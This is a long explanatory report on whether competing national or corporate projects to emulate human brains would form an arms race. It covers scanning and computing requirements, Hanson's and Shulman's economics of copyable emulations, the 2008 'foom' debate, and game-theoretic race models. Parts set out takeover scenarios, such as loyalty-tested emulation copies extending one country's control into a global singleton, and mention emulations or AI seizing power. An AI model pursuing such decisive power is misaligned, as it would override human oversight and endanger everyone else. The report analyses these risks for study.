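# Whole Brain Emulation as an Arms Race: The Risks of Competing Projects to Upload Human Brains

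## What whole brain emulation is and why a race to build it is feared

Whole brain emulation, often called mind uploading, is a proposed way of copying a particular person's brain into software. The software would reproduce the brain's workings closely enough to behave as the brain would, so it would know what the person knew and could do their job about as well. A single running copy is called an emulation, or an "em" in the economist Robin Hanson's term, but no human emulation exists.

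Since at least 2008, some writers have feared that governments or companies would race to build the first whole brain emulation, and that the race would make them careless and secretive. How seriously to take this fear depends partly on what building an emulation requires, which determines who could do it and how much warning others would get.

### Same behaviour, same causes

The usual starting point is *Whole Brain Emulation*, a technical roadmap from Oxford University. Sandberg and Bostrom (2008) wrote it after a workshop with experts on neuroscience, brain scanning and computing. They distinguish simulating a system, which means matching its outward results, from emulating it, which means matching its internal causes as well.

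Sandberg and Bostrom's strict definition treats the brain as a system with a state x(t) that changes by a rule, x(t+1) = f(I, x(t)), where I is the input, and that gives an output O(t) = g(x(t)). A second system, with state X(t) and rule F, simulates the first if it starts from nearly the same state, receives the same inputs and produces the same outputs within some tolerance. It emulates the first if F is also the same rule as f, allowing for a one-to-one relabelling of the states. No model of a brain could pass this test for long, because even three connected neurons can behave chaotically, so that tiny differences at the start grow into large ones. They therefore suggested a softer standard, in which the model's error stays below the brain's own background noise, so the emulation does something the original might have done.

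Zanichelli, Schons and colleagues (2025), in *State of Brain Emulation Report 2025*, keep the distinction and illustrate it with a language model trained on somebody's diary. The model may imitate the diarist's style and opinions very well, but if asked about a childhood event that the diary leaves out, it will probably make something up. An emulation would either remember the event or report that it did not.

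Sandberg and Bostrom also listed degrees of success, from a bare inventory of the brain's parts up to an emulation that counts as the same person. The degree that matters for a race is what they called "social role-fit emulation", software that can do everything some human job demands. They thought reaching it required no strong metaphysical assumptions. *Whole Brain Emulation and the Evolution of Superorganisms* (Shulman, 2010) similarly argues that emulations that function enough like humans could replace them in almost any mental task, whether or not they have mental states. The strategic argument can therefore leave out consciousness and personal identity, since a defence ministry could use an emulation to break codes as long as it behaved like a human code-breaker.

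### A scan, a model and a computer

The first step is to scan the brain, and present methods destroy it in the process. Technicians preserve the dead tissue with chemicals, cut it into slices some tens of nanometres thick (a nanometre is a millionth of a millimetre) and image each slice, usually with an electron microscope. Software traces the nerve cells from slice to slice, and people correct its mistakes. This produces a connectome, a map of the neurons and the connections between them. Most participants in the Oxford workshop thought a resolution of 5 × 5 × 50 nanometres would be enough, because the thinnest nerve fibres are about 50 nanometres across. Zanichelli and colleagues calculate that imaging a human brain at 10 nanometres would produce 2 to 2.8 zettabytes of data before compression. They estimate that the world's digital storage in 2025 was about 16 zettabytes.

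A connectome is a static map of the brain's connections. To simulate activity, a model must also specify how strongly each synapse (the junction between two neurons) acts on the next cell, how that cell responds, and how both change with experience. Sandberg and Bostrom's central assumption is that builders need only these local rules and enough general neuroscience to know which data matter, not a theory of how thought arises from them. *If Uploads Come First* (Hanson, 1994) compares the job to moving a program onto a new kind of computer, which a programmer can do without understanding the program if he understands the language it is written in.

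The roundworm *C. elegans* suggests that learning how neurons behave may be hard even after their wiring is mapped. Biologists published the wiring of its 302 neurons in 1986, but in 2008 they still lacked detailed measurements of how those neurons behave electrically. According to Zanichelli and colleagues, inferring function from structure remains an unsolved problem, so they treat recording the activity of living brains as a separate capability that emulation needs.

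Then there is the computer. Its size depends on how fine the model has to be, which nobody knows. Sandberg and Bostrom assumed that at some scale the smaller details stop mattering, much as a programmer can ignore the currents inside a chip. (If the brain has no such scale, they accepted, whole brain emulation is infeasible.) They set out eleven levels of detail, from broad mental modules down to quantum physics. In an informal poll the workshop's consensus fell on levels 4 to 6, though two participants suspected that early emulations might need elements of levels 8 and 9. These are some of the estimates they made in 2008 for running one human brain in real time:

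| Level | What the model tracks | Operations per second | Memory (terabytes) | Earliest year for $1 million of processing hardware |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | Average activity of groups of neurons | 10¹⁵ | 50 | 2008 to 2023 |
| 4 | The firing of individual neurons | 10¹⁸ | 8,000 | 2019 to 2042 |
| 5 | Electrical state of each part of a neuron | 10²² | 10,000 | 2033 to 2068 |
| 6 | The same, plus chemical concentrations | 10²⁵ | 10⁶ | 2044 to 2087 |
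| 9 | The same, plus proteins and their places in the cell | 10³⁰ | 10⁹ | 2063 to 2119 |

The earlier year in each pair comes from extrapolating the price of supercomputers, and the later one from extrapolating the price of ordinary computers. Both dates are for hardware only. Sandberg and Bostrom added that a billion-dollar "Manhattan project" could bring the date forward by about 11 years on the faster trend and 19 on the slower.

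Real supercomputers provide a rough check on these estimates. On the slower trend, a billion dollars should have bought 10¹⁸ operations per second by about 2023. The American supercomputer El Capitan passed that mark in 2024, and Zanichelli and colleagues price machines of its class at about $600 million, so the slower trend has held up well. The faster trend would have put such a machine in 2008, when the best real computer was hundreds of times slower. The uncertainty about the level of detail required has not shrunk, and Zanichelli and colleagues still cite the old range of 10¹⁵ to 10³⁰. They add that memory and the links between chips now limit large simulations more than raw arithmetic does.

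An emulation also needs a body and surroundings, real or simulated. The body model turns the brain's commands into movement, the surroundings respond, and the senses carry the result back to the brain. People cut off from sensation or movement show mental deficits within days, and an emulation of a person presumably would too. Sandberg and Bostrom estimate that simulating a convincing world for all the senses would take several hundred trillion operations per second, a small fraction of what emulating the brain itself would take at levels 4 to 6.

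How a race unfolds may depend on which of these pieces arrives last. Sandberg and Bostrom expected that if computing power came last, emulations of larger and larger animals would appear before human ones, giving society time to prepare. If the neural model or the interpretation of scans comes last, enough computers will already exist, and a small project could go quickly from simple brains to human ones. Later writers call this stock of available computers a hardware overhang. A government can speed up emulation by buying more processors or microscopes, but Sandberg and Bostrom thought spending would do much less to close gaps in neuroscience.

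The work would also yield valuable technologies that fall short of emulating a whole person. These include partial brain emulation, software that reproduces some part or function of a brain, such as the retina, and neuromorphic AI, which borrows the brain's methods without copying any individual's brain. *Whole brain emulation*, a profile by the career-advice group 80,000 Hours, gives as one reason for caution that brain data could speed up neuromorphic AI, which Bostrom considers less safe than other kinds. Rivals might therefore race to get ahead of one another's by-products. Although the essay *A case that whole brain emulation research is net harmful* opposes the research, it allows that racing could be worthwhile if some group had already extracted dangerous algorithms from the brain but not finished building an AI with them, and a closed-off project might complete a human emulation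 in time.

### What a government would want with one

Suppose all of this works. The result is a file, and most of the strategic interest follows from that.

Anyone who holds an emulation's file can copy it. A country needs two decades or more to raise and train an engineer, while a copy of an emulated engineer can start work at once, knowing everything the original knew. Hanson expected the number of emulations to grow as fast as factories could make hardware, if someone paid. Shulman imagined a government copying one trusted mind billions of times to staff an army, a bureaucracy and a police force that all think alike. Thieves could make copies too. Hanson warned that pirates who stole a single copy of a person might create millions of enslaved duplicates. In *Is Brain Emulation Dangerous?*, Eckersley and Sandberg (2014) thought emulation was more likely to destabilise world politics if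 computing power turns out to be easy to steal.

With enough hardware, an emulation can also run faster than a human. Hanson worked through an example of emulations running about 260 times faster than people, on molecular-scale computers that nobody has built. At that rate, an emulation would do a year's work in about 34 hours. Speed is the least certain of the advantages, at least early on. Sandberg and Bostrom noted that the first emulations will probably run slower than a living brain if computing power is scarce.

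Finally, the owner can save an emulation's state and go back to it. A backup can replace a copy that an enemy destroys, but Shulman saw larger benefits for the owner, who could save a worker at her sharpest, start a fresh copy for each short task and delete it afterwards. He thought this might multiply output severalfold. The owner could also test copies' loyalty with staged temptations, then restart the version that passed before experience changed its loyalties. He argued that such gains could quickly give one country economic and military superiority if others lacked or banned the technology.

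### Arms races, security dilemmas and first strikes

A government persuaded by Shulman's argument has reason to develop whole brain emulation quickly and to worry about who else is doing so. International relations scholars use three terms for the problems this can cause.

An arms race is a competition in which each rival speeds up or expands a programme because the other does. For example, if a bakery opens at seven, its rival across the street might open at half past six, and before long both bakers are up at four to serve the same customers as before. Unlike a sprint, an arms race has no finishing line. Rivals could keep competing after the first working emulation, over how many emulations they run and how fast. People who talk about a race to emulation tend to confuse the two kinds of race because that first emulation looks like a finishing line.

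In a security dilemma, one side's defensive steps look threatening to the other and provoke a response. Emulation seems prone to this because many of its tools have innocent uses. Sandberg and Bostrom expected medicine, computer games and ordinary neuroscience to drive much of the necessary technology. A government that funds a brain-mapping centre to study dementia is also funding a good part of the scanning equipment that emulation would need, and a suspicious rival can't easily tell which purpose came first.

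A first-strike advantage exists when whoever attacks first does much better than whoever waits, because the attack weakens the other side's ability to strike back. In a race to build emulation, the side that is behind might sabotage or bomb the leader's laboratory before the leader finishes. Knowing this, the leader might attack first. Neither side has much reason to attack unless it thinks that finishing first brings lasting power over everyone else.

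These pressures raise fears of three harms. Hurried teams might skip safety tests, and they might run damaged emulations or make risky changes to emulations because a competitor would. Teams might hide their methods and progress, leaving outsiders unable to check the work or judge how close anyone is to succeeding. Governments might use emulated people as soldiers, weapons designers or secret police, and worry less about casualties because they could restore them from backups.

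In a 2013 paper quoted by 80,000 Hours, Eth and colleagues thought a moderately cooperative outcome was most likely, though they considered whether the culture around emulation would be cooperative or competitive one of the two most uncertain factors in its future.

No one has yet emulated a human brain, so researchers can't settle the disagreement by studying an emulation and what people did to get it. The evidence consists of arguments from the properties of software, mathematical models of rivals deciding how much care to take, analogies with earlier weapons and technologies, and observation of what laboratories and funders have done so far. An otherwise sound argument may depend on a property that early emulations lack, possibly high speed, and an analogy with the atomic bomb holds only where emulation resembles a bomb. Observation is more reliable, but Zanichelli and colleagues describe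 human brain emulation as still at the proof-of-concept stage, and the fuller results so far come from worms, flies and young fish.

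## Theoretical arguments: would the first to succeed gain a decisive lead?

Racing to build an emulation makes most sense if finishing first brings a decisive lead, an advantage large enough for the winner to impose its will on all rivals. The arguments that it would build largely on the economics of Robin Hanson, who himself doubts that conclusion.

### Copies, wages and growth

In his 1994 essay, Hanson imagines an investor offering to lend an emulated contract lawyer the price of a second computer brain. A copy of her would use it to work, and would repay the loan from the copy's wages. The lawyer agrees if she thinks the copy would still find life worth living. As long as contract lawyers earn more than the minimum she would accept for a copy, she can make the same deal again, and each new copy lowers the wage slightly. Even if most emulated lawyers refuse, investors can keep copying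 the few who accept, so a large share of all contract lawyers could end up being copies of one woman. The same happens in other trades once investors lend copies the cost of retraining.

Investors would favour people willing to work for the least, so Hanson expects such people to fill the emulated population and wages to fall close to subsistence, which for an emulation is mostly the cost of renting a computer. Shulman argues that while a skilled emulation earns more than its hardware costs to rent, somebody will rent more hardware and run another copy, which raises rents and lowers wages until the two are equal. Humans probably couldn't live on such a wage, but Hanson argues that they could still get richer, because total wealth would grow and anyone who owned shares, land or loans to emulations would own part of it. Rather than ban emulations, he preferred to tax them and share the proceeds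 with people who lost out.

Easy copying is also why growth might be so fast. Today a country that keeps building factories runs short of people to work in them, so each new factory adds less than the last. Angle Journal's *Brain emulation economies* (2015) points out that factories could make emulated workers as well as machines, and suggests that output might then double in a month, a week or even less.

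Hanson's *Economics Of The Singularity* (IEEE Spectrum, 2008) reached a similar figure from history. The farming population doubled about every 900 years, some 250 times as fast as the hunter-gatherer population had. Industrial output doubles about every 15 years, 60 times as fast as the farming population did. If the next transition speeds up growth by a similar factor, he wrote, output will double in a week to a month, though dividing 15 years by 250 and by 60 gives about three weeks and three months. Two past transitions are a weak basis for a forecast, and neither involved anything like emulation.

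Hanson's formal model gives much slower growth. In a simplified notation, Hanson, in *Economic Growth Given Machine Intelligence*, puts the growth rate of output at

g = (a + αh + γp) / (1 − β − γ)

Here a is the rate at which general technology improves, h is the growth rate of the human population and p is the rate at which computers get cheaper. α, β and γ are roughly the shares of output that go to human labour, ordinary capital and computers. Hanson sets a at 1% and h at 1.5%, and assumes computer prices halve every two years, which makes p about 35%. With shares of 0.25, 0.5 and 0.02, output grows by 4.3% a year and doubles every 16 years, much as it does now.

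If machines can do every job, labour's share of 0.25 moves from α to γ. That quarter of the formula then depends on the 35% yearly fall in computer prices instead of population growth of 1.5%. Growth jumps to 45% a year, and output doubles every 18 months. Raising the shares by a fifth cuts the doubling time to less than six months, while reserving a share of 0.05 for jobs that only humans can do lengthens it to 27 months. Hanson called these choices conservative. When he let technology improve with experience, growth could keep accelerating without settling at a steady rate.

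His own work therefore allows doubling times from a week to more than two years, and some researchers doubt even the slower end. Open Philanthropy's *Could Advanced AI Drive Explosive Economic Growth* notes that growth of 30% a year is unprecedented and that a few tasks nobody can automate might hold back all the others. It concludes that explosive growth by 2100 is plausible but far from certain. Emulations would face the same bottlenecks, since an engineer who thinks a hundred times faster still has to wait for concrete to set.

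### What a few months would be worth

If every country grows fast, one pulls ahead only by starting earlier. Two illustrations with invented numbers show how much an early start could matter.

If a country has working emulations three months before anyone else and runs them at 100 times human speed, each emulated scientist gets 300 months, or 25 years, to think before a rival's first one starts work.

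As a second illustration, suppose two economies have the same output. One starts doubling its output every month, while the other doesn't grow for six months and then starts doubling at the same rate. After those six months, the first economy has doubled six times, so its output is 2⁶ = 64 times as large.

The second result depends heavily on the doubling time. Using the range in Hanson's work, a six-month lead gives the following:

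| Time output takes to double | Leader's size relative to its rival |
|---|---|
| 1 week | about 67 million times |
| 3 weeks | about 400 times |
| 1 month | 64 times |
| 3 months | 4 times |
| 6 months | 2 times |
| 18 months | 1.26 times |

The top row is implausible because the leader would run out of land, power and ore long before reaching it. In the bottom row, the leader has gained about a quarter, which helps it but doesn't let it dictate to others.

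The 25 years should count for less too, because they would help most in mathematics, software and design, where thinking is most of the work, and least where progress requires growing cells or building a chip factory. The figure also depends on a speed that the first emulations may not reach.

### The argument of November 2008

In November 2008, Hanson and Eliezer Yudkowsky, who writes about AI risk, debated on blogs whether a single AI project could suddenly outgrow the rest of the world, an outcome they nicknamed "foom". Hanson used emulation as his example because he understood that scenario best.

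In *Emulations Go Foom* (2008), Hanson expects dozens of groups to try to build an emulation once a project with a 1% chance of success costs less than a billion dollars. Most fail within a decade. Eventually one makes a sane, cooperative emulation that may cost too much to sell, and the team tries to make it cheaper by trial and error. News gets out, and investors pour money into its competitors. Hanson finds it hard to see how the leader could be much more than a year ahead, and he thinks the first team to make an emulation might not be the first to sell one. The winner might earn trillions, and a leading nation might dominate the world as Britain did after the Industrial Revolution. But he does not expect anyone to take over the world unless there is a powerful cartel or a strong world government.

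Shulman replied in the comments that copying itself makes it easy to build a cartel. He described a national project that would scan only able and loyal experts, test the loyalty of their copies and give them the country's server farms. The copies would improve their own software at enormous speed, then extend the country's control over the rest of the planet. This would create a singleton, Nick Bostrom's term for a single global decision-making authority that no rival can challenge. Hanson thought that a project seeking profit would choose people for their sanity and earning power, and that their copies would quarrel as twins and ideologues do. Shulman considered the assumption that the project would seek profit "a big if", because he very much doubted that an American or Chinese president who understood the stakes would leave such a firm in private hands. Hanson replied that Shulman's comments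 sounded like "crazy paranoid rants".

Shulman's *Brain Emulation and Hard Takeoff*, posted the same day, gives the mechanism more exactly. Let s be the stock of knowledge about emulation design, measured in researcher-years, h the amount of hardware the project has, and e the number of emulated researchers that one unit of hardware can run. Then

ds/dt = h × e(s)

The researchers add to the knowledge, which reduces the computing power each emulation needs, so the same hardware can run more researchers. Shulman's main point about h is that a few thousand humans would still be making good progress when the first affordable emulation appeared, and a government that handed over its data centres to emulations could replace those humans with millions of better researchers.

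His equation supports part of this, since ten times the hardware brings every improvement ten times sooner. But whether progress speeds up or slows down depends on how e rises with s, which extra hardware doesn't change. If e rises in proportion to s, knowledge grows exponentially; if it rises more steeply, knowledge explodes; if it rises only with the square root of s, the percentage growth rate keeps falling. Hanson expected large savings at first and small, hard-won ones later. Yudkowsky thought that anyone who could make emulations a thousand times cheaper without driving them insane would also know enough to upgrade them. Nobody can measure e, because no emulations exist. In *Against the singularity hypothesis*, Thorstad (2024) similarly finds that the case for an explosion in self-improving AI rests on growth assumptions without enough support.

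Hanson also objected that the leader's own emulation researchers are not really cheap, since it gives up the rent it could charge for them, and that rivals with money can pay for research too. Shulman answered that a project which alone knows how to run emulations affordably gets far more research per dollar than rivals who must hire humans. He seems right about this as long as the leader keeps the design to itself. If it rents emulations out, as Hanson expected it to do for the revenue, rivals can hire the same minds and the leader loses much of its advantage.

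### Miller's dilemma and Hanson's reply

On the same day, the economist James Miller described a slower route to a race. Miller's *Billion Dollar Bots* starts from the fact that builders can make up for poor software with more hardware, which they can rent. He estimated that with $300 million, a group could rent about $3 billion worth of computers for a thousand hours, enough to prove that it had made an emulation. The emulation might take ten seconds to think what a human thinks in one. Nobody would profit from it directly, but everybody would expect computers to keep getting cheaper and emulations to remake society within their lifetimes.

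Miller thought governments would respond by spending trillions on crash programmes. He foresaw a prisoner's dilemma in which the American and Chinese militaries might both prefer a slower pace that left time to make emulations safe, but each would gain by taking huge risks to improve its odds of winning, whatever the other did. He hoped the United States would be so far ahead that China wouldn't try, but China's growth made him doubt it.

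Miller's race could happen even if the first emulations gave no one a decisive lead. Going from a tenth of human speed to a hundred times human speed takes a thousandfold improvement. If computer prices halve every two years, as in Hanson's model, hardware alone would take about 20 years to provide it. Better software could shorten the wait considerably, but there might still be years when emulations exist without giving anyone much power. Governments could use those years to race or to negotiate.

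Hanson replied to Miller that there need not be a "race" to "win", and a week later he expanded on this in *Total Tech Wars*. Every new technology helps some people more than others, so anyone can describe it as a conflict, and any conflict as a total war in which no side may share or compromise. Such a description can be self-fulfilling, because a group that expects its rivals to fight for total victory has to prepare for the same fight. Hanson saw nothing in emulation, apart from its size, that leads to total war. He had told Shulman that emulations are cheaper labour, which firms and nations would adopt for profit as they adopt other things that cut costs, whereas nuclear weapons are good only for war. He also warned that governments tend to overrate the advantage of being first.

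He did concede that a group could gain enormous wealth very suddenly if it achieved the last breakthrough in modelling the brain when computers were already far cheaper than human workers. If the group also believed itself to be in a total war, it might turn that wealth into overwhelming military power.

Yudkowsky answered that expectations matter only in some circumstances, and he described three cases. If progress is smooth, nobody can take everything, even when rivals share nothing. If progress is steep, a leader pulls away by hoarding but stays one among many by sharing. If there are cliffs, somebody will get the option of taking over the world no matter how much everyone has shared. Fears can be self-fulfilling in the second case, because the outcome depends on whether the leader shares. Yudkowsky put AI in the third case and didn't say where emulation belongs. Emulation seems to fit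 the second case best if the first emulations are slow and expensive, which would make Hanson's warning about loose talk quite important. The scenario Hanson conceded is closer to the third case.

Shulman denied that he thought peace was impossible. He wanted treaties backed by inspection because the alternative was to trust the motives of whoever was ahead.

Governments have not followed Hanson's advice on AI. The White House's *Artificial Intelligence and the Great Divergence* (2026) compares AI to the Industrial Revolution, which let some nations pull ahead of the rest, and refers to "American AI dominance". This makes it more plausible that officials would also see emulation as a contest, but no more plausible that they would be right to see it that way.

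### Leaks, trade and spare computers

The length of the lead is less disputed than the tone of the argument suggests. Hanson granted the first project a lead of about a year, which would amount to a century of thinking for an emulation running at 100 times human speed. He disagreed with Shulman about what the leader could do before others caught up.

Hanson's argument against a decisive lead relied partly on inventions leaking to competitors. He argued that humans left chimpanzees so far behind because chimpanzees could not copy human inventions, whereas neighbours soon learned from the first farmers and industrialists. Shulman pointed out that firms commonly keep technical secrets for months. Leaks would also have to happen very quickly to prevent a large lead, since emulations running at 100 times human speed would experience nearly four years in the two weeks that a secret lasted. Yudkowsky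 gave the extreme example of emulations running 10,000 times faster than people, for whom a 50-minute lead is about a year. His example assumed factories that could rebuild the world's computers almost at once. Without such factories, the emulations would have to wait for somebody to build a plant before they could use a better chip.

Emulation might even make secrets easier to keep. In a reply to *Could one country outgrow the rest of the world*, an essay about advanced AI, one reader argues that leaks and spying will drop sharply once AI systems do the sensitive work, because no human will know enough to give the secrets away. This argument applies less well to emulated people, who would have the loyalties and grievances of the humans they came from. A project could scan only its most devoted staff, as Shulman proposed, but they might not stay devoted. A thief could also get a working emulation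 by copying one file, without understanding how it works.

Even if secrets hold, the leader still has to decide whether to trade. In an essay he reposted two days before *Total Tech Wars*, Hanson accused futurists of "dreams of autarky", in which groups can make everything they need. A country whose output doubles every month needs its supplies of chips, metals and electricity to double every month too, and some of those will come from abroad. This looks like a serious obstacle to the 64-fold lead, at least until the leader has built most of the supply chain at home.

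Davidson (2025), in *Could one country outgrow the rest of the world after AGI?*, considers the same problem for AI that can match humans generally. If all countries grow at the same steady rate, a leader that is 64 times larger stays 64 times larger. It pulls further ahead only if growth speeds up as an economy gets bigger. Davidson thinks this could happen for a time, and that the leading country might end up producing more than 99% of world output without attacking anyone. But he thinks the leader would have to try hard to achieve this. A country that trades and shares technology for ordinary profit, as Hanson expected, might never reach that share.

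Whether the first to succeed gains a decisive lead may depend most on computing power. If neuroscience is the last requirement to be met, a hardware overhang would let the leader run many fast copies immediately. In *Why early singularities are softer* (2010), Sandberg reports an argument he and Shulman made about the opposite case in AI, where hardware is the bottleneck. They argued that the first human-level system will use about as much computing power as its makers can afford, leaving little for copies.

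Sandberg and Bostrom's estimates suggest that the same is true of emulations. If modelling the firing of individual neurons is enough, one emulation needs roughly one $600 million supercomputer, so running it at 100 times human speed would take about a hundred such machines, costing $60 billion. If the model must track the electrical state of each part of a neuron, even one emulation at normal speed would take some 10,000 machines, which no government could spare. The 25-year illustration therefore fits a late breakthrough far better than an early one.

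That gives some people a reason to hurry. Hanson argued in 1994 that delay would make the change more sudden, more unequal and more likely to cause military trouble, and he favoured speeding up the research. Sandberg also suggested working harder on scanning and neuroscience so that emulation might arrive while computing power was still the limiting factor. This advice is sound only if the work closes the gaps in neuroscience soon. Otherwise, computers keep improving and the overhang grows anyway.

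### Countries that regulate and countries that don't

A country could also fall behind even if it didn't lose the race to the first emulation. Shulman argued in 2010 that national rules on emulations would be hard to keep. Suppose one country limits copying, or forbids owners to delete copies when a task is done, and another does neither. The permissive country gets more work from the same computers, so it grows faster. With output doubling every few weeks, it soon gains a military advantage as well. The stricter country can drop its rules, or keep them and see the other's influence spread, possibly by force. A large enough lead would let the permissive country disarm everybody else. Shulman expected such pressures to continue unless some form of global governance could control them.

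How quickly this happens again depends on growth rates. Suppose two countries have economies of equal size, but regulation makes one take twice as long to double its output. If the permissive country's economy doubles every month and the strict country's every two months, the first will be 64 times as large as the second after a year. With doubling times of 18 and 36 months, it will be only 26% larger. In that slower case, the strict country would have several years to bargain, copy the useful parts of its rival's policy or form a bloc with others.

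Hanson noted in 1994 that a ban in one country would merely move the work to another unless there was a strong international agreement, so he favored letting the transition happen and taxing it. Shulman responded to the same weakness of national rules by favoring coordination between countries. His conclusion seems better suited to the danger he describes, because a rival country can also decline to impose a tax.

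### After winning, then what?

Even a country with a clear lead would have to use it before the others caught up. Gwern, in *'Winning' AI Arms Races* (2024), asks people who want the United States to race China to advanced AI what they would do with the year or so they might gain. The United States could sabotage Chinese computers, press for a ban and bomb the laboratories of anyone who ignored it, license the technology to China, or do nothing and enjoy a year of rapid growth. Gwern suspects that a government would choose something easy and temporary, and that its public win would show rivals that advanced AI can be built. His precedent is the atomic bomb, which the United States had first. The mathematician John von Neumann favoured striking the Soviet Union before it could catch up, but the government never did.

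*Counter-considerations on AI arms races* (Mateusz, 2025), written at the research group Convergence Analysis, adds that being much stronger is often not enough to get one's way, as the United States found in Vietnam and Afghanistan. Sabotage by computer is difficult too. Stuxnet, the software that damaged Iran's nuclear programme, took years to prepare, and China would be a harder target. More thinking time might help with such preparation, but much of the work is gathering intelligence in the outside world, which would not speed up.

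Nuclear weapons are a further obstacle. IAPS's *Crucial Considerations in ASI Deterrence* argues that even a superintelligent AI would struggle to disable them all, because a state can cut its command systems off from outside networks, and a nearly complete success could still leave dozens of warheads ready to fire. In Shulman's scenario, nuclear weapons protect the leader from attack while its emulations work. They would also protect the laggard, unless the leader's emulations devised a missile defence and built it in time.

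The leader might do better to offer a bargain. Mateusz credits Dario Amodei, chief executive of the AI company Anthropic, with one of the few specific plans, in which a coalition of democracies gains military superiority and shares the benefits of AI with countries that support it. A country with emulations could try something similar, but it would probably have to share what the emulations produced rather than the emulations themselves, since a partner who received even one could copy it.

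## Game models: how rivalry produces haste

Governments may cut corners to build the first emulation if they expect it to bring a decisive lead. James Miller made this argument informally in 2008, using a prisoner's dilemma. Game theorists have since modelled such races in detail, but nearly all of their models are about AI, and some of the assumptions suit emulation poorly.

### Two countries, careful or hasty

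*A Prisoner's Dilemma in the Race to Artificial General Intelligence* (Abraham, Kavner and Moon, 2025), a report for the research organisation RAND, describes two countries that must each choose between careful and hasty development. The country that finishes first gets a benefit, A, and the other gets a smaller benefit, B. If both make the same choice, each has an even chance of winning. If only one rushes, the careful country wins with probability x, which is less than half. If either rushes, both lose c, which stands for the risk of a disaster that hurts everybody.

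Suppose A is 10, B is 2, x is 0.25 and c is 1. The expected payoffs are as follows, with the first country's number first:

| | Second country is careful | Second country rushes |
|---|---|---|
| First country is careful | 6, 6 | 3, 7 |
| First country rushes | 7, 3 | 5, 5 |

If the second country is careful, the first gets 7 by rushing and 6 by being careful. If the second country rushes, the first gets 5 by rushing and 3 by being careful. The first country does better by rushing either way, and so does its rival. This is a prisoner's dilemma, because both rush and get 5 each when they could have had 6 each by being careful.

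Now raise the cost c from 1 to 3:

| | Second country is careful | Second country rushes |
|---|---|---|
| First country is careful | 6, 6 | 1, 5 |
| First country rushes | 5, 1 | 3, 3 |

A country that rushes against a careful rival now gets 5, but it would get 6 by being careful too, so it has no reason to rush if it trusts its rival to be careful. If it expects the rival to rush, it should still rush, because it gets 3 by rushing and only 1 by being careful. Game theorists call this a stag hunt, after two hunters who can catch a stag only by working together, but who will each go after a rabbit if they doubt the other.

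Rushing against a careful rival raises a country's chance of winning by 0.5 − x, and winning is worth A − B more than losing. The game is a prisoner's dilemma if the product of these, (0.5 − x)(A − B), is greater than c, and a stag hunt if it is smaller. In the example, the product is 2. In a stag hunt, each side will keep a treaty if it is convinced that the other will too, but in a prisoner's dilemma each side would cheat even if it were sure the other would comply.

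*The AI Race is Not a Prisoner’s Dilemma*, a 2026 forum post, applies similar reasoning to AI. Let W be the value of winning, D the badness of losing control of the AI, and q the chance of losing control. A country that builds while its rival holds back has an expected payoff of (1 − q)W − qD, and its payoff is zero if neither builds. It therefore prefers mutual restraint once q exceeds W/(W + D). A country that considers losing control nine times as bad as winning is good would prefer restraint at any risk above 10%.

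In both of these games, a country that expects its rival to rush should rush too. Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues (2026), in *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?*, find that this can change if the risk depends on how careful the winner was. They assume that a state that wins by racing to build superintelligent AI has a 15% chance of causing a catastrophe, while a state that pauses has none but is less likely to win. Suppose two equally capable states are in a winner-takes-all race, with the low technological uncertainty of one of the paper's examples. According to the paper's formulas, both race if a catastrophe would be less than about 1.6 times as bad as a win would be good. Between 1.6 and 8.9 times, the game is a stag hunt. Above 8.9 times, each state would pause even if the other raced. If the loser keeps 30% of the value of winning, the two thresholds drop to about 0.8 and 5.9. When one state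 is well ahead, it may pause while the other races to catch up.

*Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025) reaches the much bleaker conclusion that even an enormous catastrophe deters nobody from moving first if it would hurt everyone alike. The loss enters every player's payoff in the same way, so it cancels out of the decision. The same happens in the right-hand columns of the tables above, where the rival is already rushing and the first country loses c whatever it does. The disagreement is about whether one side's restraint makes a catastrophe less likely. If the rival is certain to take the same risk anyway, a country that holds back gives up the prize without reducing the danger.

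It's less obvious that emulation would cause large shared harm. A badly made emulation might suffer terribly without harming other countries. The shared dangers are war and emulations seizing power. A government that dismisses both would set c close to zero and see little reason to want mutual caution.

*Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (2026) describes an experimental game in which haste can be better for both players. In each round, two unsafe players earn 2 each and two safe players earn 1 each. Only the risk of ruin at the end can make mutual haste a mistake. Over a whole race, players who are always safe expect 59 each, and players who are always unsafe expect 68 × (1 − p) each, where p is the risk of ruin. Haste is therefore better for both until p passes about 13%. As the title indicates, falling behind pushed players towards unsafe choices.

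### Racing to the Precipice

The tables allow only two levels of care. In *Racing to the Precipice*, Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman (2013) let each team choose any level, so their model can be used to calculate how much a race reduces safety. They designed it for AI but thought it could apply to other technological races in which finishing first brings a large advantage.

In Armstrong and colleagues' model, each team has some capability and chooses a safety level s between 0 (no precautions) and 1 (total safety). Its score is its capability minus s, and the team with the highest score wins. The winner's project succeeds with probability s and otherwise ends in disaster. A team gets 1 if it succeeds, 0 if there is a disaster and 1 − e if a rival succeeds, where e is called enmity. At e = 0, a team doesn't care which team succeeds, and at e = 1 it thinks a rival's success is as bad as a disaster.

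Suppose there are two teams that know each other's capabilities, and one leads by a gap Δ. If the leader chooses safety s, the follower can overtake it only by choosing a safety level below s − Δ. That would give the follower an expected payoff of just under s − Δ. If it lets the leader win, it gets s(1 − e), because the leader succeeds with probability s and the follower values that success at 1 − e. The follower therefore has no reason to overtake as long as

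s − Δ ≤ s(1 − e)

which simplifies to s ≤ Δ/e. The leader wants to be as safe as it can without losing, so it chooses s = Δ/e, or total safety if the gap is at least as large as e. This matches the formula that Armstrong and colleagues give.

With a gap of 0.2 and enmity of 1, the leader chooses a safety level of 0.2, so the chance of disaster is 80%. With enmity of 0.5, it chooses 0.4, and the chance of disaster falls to 60%. Doubling the gap instead would have had the same effect. Safety is lowest in a tie, when any enmity at all reduces it to zero.

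The danger also depends on how many teams compete and what they know. The table below uses the formulas from *Racing to the Precipice*. It assumes capabilities are spread evenly between 0 and 2, so differences in capability can matter up to twice as much as differences in precautions.

| Teams | Enmity | Disaster risk if nobody knows any team's capability | If each team knows only its own | If everyone knows everyone's |
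|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.5 | 0% | 19% | 23% |
| 5 | 0.5 | 20% | 44% | 45% |
| 2 | 1 | 0% | 33% | 42% |
| 5 | 1 | 60% | 67% | 67% |

Adding teams makes outcomes worse in every column here, except when teams know only their own capabilities and skill matters a great deal. In that case, only weak teams take risks, and a weak team is unlikely to beat a large field. According to *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (2026), Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues similarly used a separate model to show that splitting an industry among more firms shifts a fixed pool of resources towards speed.

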